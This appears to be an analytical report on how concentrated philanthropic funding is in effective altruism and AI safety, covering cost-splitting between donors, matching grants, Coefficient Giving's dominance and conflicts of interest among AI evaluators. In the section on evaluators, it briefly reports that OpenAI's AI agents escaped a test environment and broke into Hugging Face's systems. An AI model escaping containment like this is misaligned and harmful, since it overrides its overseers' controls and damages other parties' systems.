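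The dispute over 80% was about what to count. GiveWell had expected Good Ventures to give slightly more to the top charities in 2014 than all individuals combined, which suggests a share just above half. Comparing total wealth would give a share much closer to Hoffman's figure. Karnofsky preferred to count what individuals might give over the long run, and thought 50% was within the plausible range. He also worried that a share based on current giving would reward other donors for giving less.

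Some defenders of splitting argued more generally that if two donors like the same charity but have different second choices, a cooperative arrangement would not leave either paying for all of it. Critics answered that this works for two donors who can talk to each other, but a large funder facing a crowd has to choose alone, and good work may go unfunded if it guesses wrong. They also thought full funding would free small donors to look for new projects that large funders had missed. Others doubted this would help much, since several grant programs already supported new projects.

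### Gaps that last more than a year

Under splitting, a $1 gift from an individual was supposed to add $1 to a charity's funding. Critics pointed out that this holds only within a single year. If the charity still needs money the following year, the large donor will calculate its half from a gap that the individual's gift has made smaller, so part of that gift will have replaced the large donor's money.

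Suppose a charity has a $100 million gap, no new needs arise, and a large donor fills half of the remaining gap at the start of each year. If nobody else gives, the donor pays $50 million in the first year and $25 million in the second, for a total of $75 million. Suppose instead that an individual gives $1 million during the first year. The second year then opens with a gap of $49 million, so the large donor pays $24.5 million, and the charity receives $75.5 million in total. The $1 million gift has added only $500,000 to the charity's funding, and after another year it will have added only $250,000.

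In practice, some funding opportunities disappear if nobody pays for them in time. If a tenth of the unfilled gap disappears each year, a $100 gift eventually adds about $18. If half disappears each year, it adds about $67. Early money can also help a young charity grow and so enlarge its later gap, which has the opposite effect. In 2014, GiveWell noticed that gifts in one year might reduce Good Ventures' grants in the next, but considered the link indirect and rough because circumstances changed so much from year to year. A large donor could avoid most of the problem by paying half of each year's new needs, but this would leave more of the old ones unmet.

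### Replacing a dominant funder with small gifts

A calculation that circulated within effective altruism in 2024 applied similar arithmetic to the whole movement. It estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $691 million in 2023 and that the movement's other funders and individual donors gave about $87 million, which made Open Philanthropy's share 89%. If all of this money went to the same set of organizations and they had no other income, Open Philanthropy also supplied 89% of their combined budgets. One organization could get less than half of its budget from Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's share of the others' combined budgets would then be above 89%.

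If a 50% limit had applied to all of these organizations, and everyone else had still given $87 million, their total income could not have exceeded $174 million, less than a quarter of what they actually received.

According to the same analysis, finding several donors was plausible for an organization with a budget under $500,000, difficult for one between $500,000 and $5 million, and basically impossible above that. Members of the movement who chose high-paying careers in order to donate might together give $25 million to $50 million a year, which would be useful but could replace only a small part of Open Philanthropy's giving.

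The 89% figure depends heavily on who counts as a funder. It leaves out GiveWell's $318 million because much of that came from people outside effective altruism and some came from Open Philanthropy. Including all of it would lower the share to about 63%, though that would count some money twice. Commenters also objected that government agencies and other wealthy donors support many of the same causes without belonging to the movement, and that some avoid the label on purpose. Other commenters expected large gifts from early employees of AI companies. The reply was that one more funder of moderate size might lower the share from 89% to 85%. This reply is fair for organizations that few outsiders would support, such as those that build the movement, but much less so for global health charities.

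Raising the rest also takes time. Suppose the organization with the $4 million budget has to find a second $1 million from outside donors to satisfy a 50% cap. If the average gift is $50,000, it needs twenty more gifts. If one application in three succeeds and each takes 20 hours, the staff will spend 1,200 hours on sixty applications. That is more than half of one person's working year, and much of the work will recur annually. A larger grant from the main funder might have taken a few days. New donors can bring benefits that justify the effort, especially if their money would otherwise have done little good, but they can also pull the organization toward their own priorities, much as a dominant funder can.

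### Dividing the bill by procedure

Funders can agree on a procedure for sharing costs instead of asking each grantee to find several funders. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, launched a platform for this in 2026. According to its chief executive in Habryka (2026), *Lightcone Commons*, organizations submit one application that all participating funders can read. Each funder ranks the projects it wants to support and lists an amount for each. A funder can also delegate some or all of its decisions to evaluators, who make their own lists. When two funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to the total each is giving in that round.

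In Habryka's example, one funder is willing to take a project to $100,000 and another to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to what each is giving away in the round, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. If the first is giving away $10 million and the second $5 million, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. Without the second funder, the project would have received only $100,000, all from the first. The second funder's $83,000 therefore adds $50,000 to this project and frees $33,000 for the first funder to give elsewhere. This is still funging, but both funders can see it and have accepted the rule behind it.

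Lightcone Commons describes the same problem as Alice and Bob's, that everyone in charity wants to pay last. The procedure removes much of the reason to wait, because funders on the platform can see each other's lists and revise their own, and the round ends only when all of them approve the result. A funder could still rank a popular project low and hope that others will pay for it, though the others might notice. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, so a $20 million round costs about $1 million in fees before any discounts for large funders. Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours choosing one.

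Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of funders included $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on condition that others gave $10 million, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Pledges from everyone except Tallinn totaled roughly $14 million. Tallinn's condition was a one-time implicit match. The dollar that brought the others' total to $10 million could trigger his whole gift, but giving beyond that would not increase it. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants.

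Even when donors split a grant fairly, the grantee can still end up with a dominant funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses an older version of the same process, lists a 2026 grant to a network for research on the theory of AI agents, with $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 (82%) from Moskovitz. One person's money can also reach a grantee by more than one route. A reader of Habryka's announcement raised this point by asking whether a grant from Coefficient Giving could count as a match for Moskovitz's gifts through the platform. If an organization got half its income from Coefficient Giving and half from a grant split like the 2026 one, it would satisfy a 50% limit on each source, but up to 91% of its money could come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

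## How does the norm apply to AI safety nonprofits?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave about $400 million in 2025, or 72% of the $554 million listed, according to estimates in a 2026 list of the field's funders. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, gave $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million. Coefficient Giving is expected to give $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to 56%. This is mostly because Longview is expected to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025.

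These percentages are rough. The 2026 figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are extrapolated from what they had given partway through the year. If they gave nothing more that year, Coefficient Giving's share would be two thirds. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give through one another. Estimates of the field's size also differ. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what AI safety received from philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving later reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, which would be only 22% to 37% of that total, though the $168 million may not include all its policy grants.

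If the listed funders all supported the same organizations, and those organizations had no other income, a 50% cap would have limited Coefficient Giving to $154 million in 2025, ruling out more than 60% of what it gave. In 2026 the cap would let it give about $790 million, ruling out a fifth of its giving. A limit on one funder's share would therefore remove a much smaller share of the field's funding than in 2025, provided that the new money reaches the same organizations.

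### What individual organizations disclose

An organization can depend on Coefficient Giving much more or much less than the field as a whole does. Few organizations publish the share of their income that each funder supplies, and the size of a grant alone does not show what share of income it provides.

| Organization | Disclosed support from Coefficient Giving | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions (2026) | 100% at launch |
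| Long-Term Future Fund | Match of up to $3.5 million (2023) | Less than half historically, as of 2023 |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million (2025); over $70 million for two years (2026) | Unknown |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years (2026) | Unknown |
| FAR.AI | Part of over $30 million in commitments from several funders (2025) | Unknown |
| METR | None named | Unknown |

Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is the clearest case of dependence on one funder. It was about a month old when it announced its grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution calls Coefficient Giving its "sole funder to start" and says it hopes to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources once its methods have succeeded. The last $52 million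 of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. MIRI's 2017 grant, by contrast, depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Resolution will also regrant a small part of its money to other researchers. Any who already have a Coefficient Giving grant will seem to have two funders, although the money for both grants comes from Coefficient Giving.

Redwood Research develops ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts the grant at $36,566,000, awarded in November 2025. The headline implies that Redwood depends on this grant, but the article doesn't report its budget or other income. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said its staff had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years, without saying whether that included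 the earlier grant. Redwood would have to spend $70 million a year for $35 million a year to be only half of its budget. Coefficient Giving is therefore probably its dominant funder, though the published figures don't prove it.

Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive nearly $23 million a year from Coefficient Giving. According to the same announcement, this renewal is more than double the funder's support over the previous four years, which must have averaged under $8.5 million a year. Yearly support is rising to at least 2.7 times that average. Epoch is also roughly tripling its capacity, so Coefficient Giving's share of its budget, whatever it was before, may not change much.

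Two other organizations name their supporters without saying how much each gave, so either could get most of its money from one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research and events organization, including Coefficient Giving, and credits diversified funding with protecting its independence. METR, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, names more than a dozen sources of support and does not mention Coefficient Giving.

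### Coefficient Giving's appeal for more funders

In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had instead described this limit as its own practice. Coefficient Giving told donors that the grantees' target could create an implicit match of about $1 from Good Ventures for each $1 they gave. It had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

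It also told outside donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. This is plausible for good projects that Good Ventures declines to support. But the organization was trying to attract donors and gave no calculation for its estimate.

Policy groups have a further reason to want several funders, because who pays for their work can affect whether people listen to them. According to the appeal, right-of-center groups benefit from having identifiably right-of-center funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones. Open Philanthropy's AI staff had made a similar point in late 2024, adding that some organizations could do more good if most or all of their money came from sources other than Good Ventures. For example, a group might want to avoid funders with ties to particular AI companies,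 in which case even a 30% share from Good Ventures could be too much.

Critics replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so a group it wouldn't support had few real alternatives. The staff disputed that figure, especially for AI policy. They said Good Ventures was not the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy, but other donors had millions of dollars available for it. They also said they had found few projects worth funding. Critics thought Good Ventures' preferences partly caused this scarcity, since people are less likely to start groups that the largest funder won't support. Both could be right, and counting good proposals would not settle the matter, because the count would leave out groups that were never started.

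### The match for EA Funds

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy tried to make two of its grantees less dependent on it. EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, and to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. The match would last six months and pay up to $3.5 million to each fund. Both funds' chairs also worked at Open Philanthropy and would step down from the funds.

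One reason was that some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than its own grantmaker thought necessary. This is unusually direct evidence that a funder can influence a grantee without asking for anything. Open Philanthropy also didn't want the funds to become more dependent on other major donors, so it refused to match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.

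In a two-to-one match, the matching funder supplies two thirds of the matched money. The Long-Term Future Fund had previously received most of its money from others, so the match could have raised Open Philanthropy's share. But the match reduced Open Philanthropy's discretion, because outside donors now decided how much each fund received. A limit on the funder's share would have applied equally to this arrangement and to an ordinary grant of the same size.

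By December 21, the Long-Term Future Fund had used its full match, which required $1.75 million in eligible gifts. The EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match and did not expect to use the rest before the end-of-January deadline. It could lose up to $2.2 million because it had too few outside donors. EA Funds had warned from the start that it would have to spend much more time on fundraising and would probably turn down projects it considered worth funding.

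### The case for paying quickly and in full

Coefficient Giving defended its larger grants in 2026 mainly by arguing that AI might transform the world within a few years and that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It had also simplified its approvals. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's grant took six weeks.

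Searching for other donors can slow an organization down. In the EA Funds match, the Long-Term Future Fund took up to four and a half months to raise $1.75 million, even with $2 added to every $1 donated. Resolution would have needed about sixty times as much to match the unconditional part of its grant. Its donors would have been wealthier than most of the fund's donors, so the search might not have taken sixty times as long, but it could easily have delayed hiring by months.

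Coefficient Giving also expected its grants to prepare the field for new donors, who could then support organizations already able to use large sums. If that happens, a dominant funder will have made diversification easier. But neither Coefficient Giving nor Resolution has announced when Resolution should have other funders or what share of its budget they should provide.

Faster grantmaking can also leave decisions to fewer people within the funder. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This greatly shortens the wait for applicants, but it means two people's judgment can determine most of an organization's budget.

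### Whether another funder could take over

A widely discussed argument in 2026 was that concentration should be judged by whether anyone else could supply most of an organization's budget if its present majority funder left. By this test, the size of the budget matters as much as the percentage that comes from one funder. An organization that gets all of its $500,000 from Coefficient Giving might find a replacement fairly easily. Redwood would have more trouble replacing $35 million a year, which is as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole field in 2025. Resolution's $160 million is slightly more than all the listed funders besides Coefficient Giving gave that year combined.

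The same argument favored two funders the size of Coefficient Giving over one twice as large, because grantees would be safer and one funder could support good work that the other overlooked. Coefficient Giving, for example, wrote that it had been slow to recognize the growing value of technical safety research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had supported some of it in the meantime.

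More funders would also mean more chances for somebody to pay for a harmful project. If each of *n* funders would mistakenly approve such a project with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 5% chance of error, the risk is 5% with one funder, about 10% with two and 54% with fifteen. The argument's defenders replied that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, that they could compare notes, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Comparing notes helps more than having fewer funders, but it also makes their judgments more alike, which having several funders was supposed to avoid.

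Having more funders makes it more likely that someone funds a harmful project, but less likely that a good project goes unfunded. If each funder independently has a 40% chance of rejecting a good project, two funders will both reject it only 16% of the time. The case for a second large funder is therefore strongest for work that is unlikely to do much harm, such as collecting data on AI progress. It is weaker for research that could make AI systems more capable or for campaigns that could turn governments against safety rules.

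Other objections concerned the difficulty of building a second large grantmaker. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new organization might hire them away from Coefficient Giving and end up with the same views. Its early grants would probably be worse. The person arguing for a new grantmaker accepted these drawbacks as temporary, and disclosed a financial interest, since they advise donors and run a small fund. Coefficient Giving's staff had written in 2024 that they hoped for several funders on the scale of Good Ventures.

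### Evaluators with the same funders

Independence matters most for organizations that examine AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, who spent six days on its premises, TNW reported. Berger defended philanthropy's role in such work, saying governments move more slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

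In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned whether evaluators of this kind are independent at all. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, had called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. But many of its members have received money from the same few charities, whose billionaire backers have also invested in AI companies, and staff move among the evaluators, charities and AI companies. Bak-Coleman's test, taken from METR's own conflict of interest policy, was whether a reasonable outsider who knew all this would trust an evaluation much less.

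A limit on each funder's share would not answer this objection, because five charities with similar investments could each supply 20%. Disclosing those investments would come closer to answering it. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticized the forum's independence standard for not requiring disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. The standard bars the company under evaluation from financially controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI in 2026. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent the assessment.

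Coefficient Giving's main funders have had a similar connection. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This removes the most obvious motive for wanting a favorable evaluation of Anthropic, but the nonprofit could still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise. Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply about charitable transfers and answered that the appearance of independence matters too. Still, shared funders are only a reason to look more closely, and the articles do not show that any evaluator changed its findings to please a funder.

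### Money from AI companies' shareholders

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, as Pollard reported. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. TNW described an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, 2% of the annual giving would be $740 million, nearly as much as all the listed AI safety funders except Coefficient Giving were expected to give in 2026.

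This money could do more than any cap to end Coefficient Giving's dominance. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role." Thousands of new donors would bring different judgments and might support projects that Good Ventures avoids. But their wealth depends on a few companies that tend to do well or badly at the same time, so they would protect a grantee's finances less than the same number of donors with unrelated sources of wealth would.

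Suppose an evaluator gets 40% of its income from Anthropic shareholders, 30% from the OpenAI Foundation and 30% from a funder with no exposure to AI, which satisfies a 50% limit. If AI shares then fall by 80% and gifts fall in proportion, the evaluator loses 56% of its income, more than if it had lost a funder that supplied half. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that two existing funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also had a lot of their wealth tied to AI. A commenter on Chen's draft suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less after a crash. That may be true for research aimed at more powerful future systems, but companies would still be using the systems they had already built, perhaps with less money for safety.

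The source of the money can also create a conflict of interest, depending on the grantee's work. There is little conflict if an Anthropic employee pays for mathematical research that any company could use. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project. That money reaches researchers through a separate fund, not directly from OpenAI. FAR.AI's principal supporters include a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies. This support makes FAR.AI less dependent on Coefficient Giving but gives it a financial link to companies whose systems it studies.

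METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was previously open to gifts from such employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. The ban protects METR's credibility better than the earlier limit did, but it also excludes many of the people who are about to become large donors. An evaluator that follows METR's example may have to accept a larger share of its budget from one of the remaining funders.
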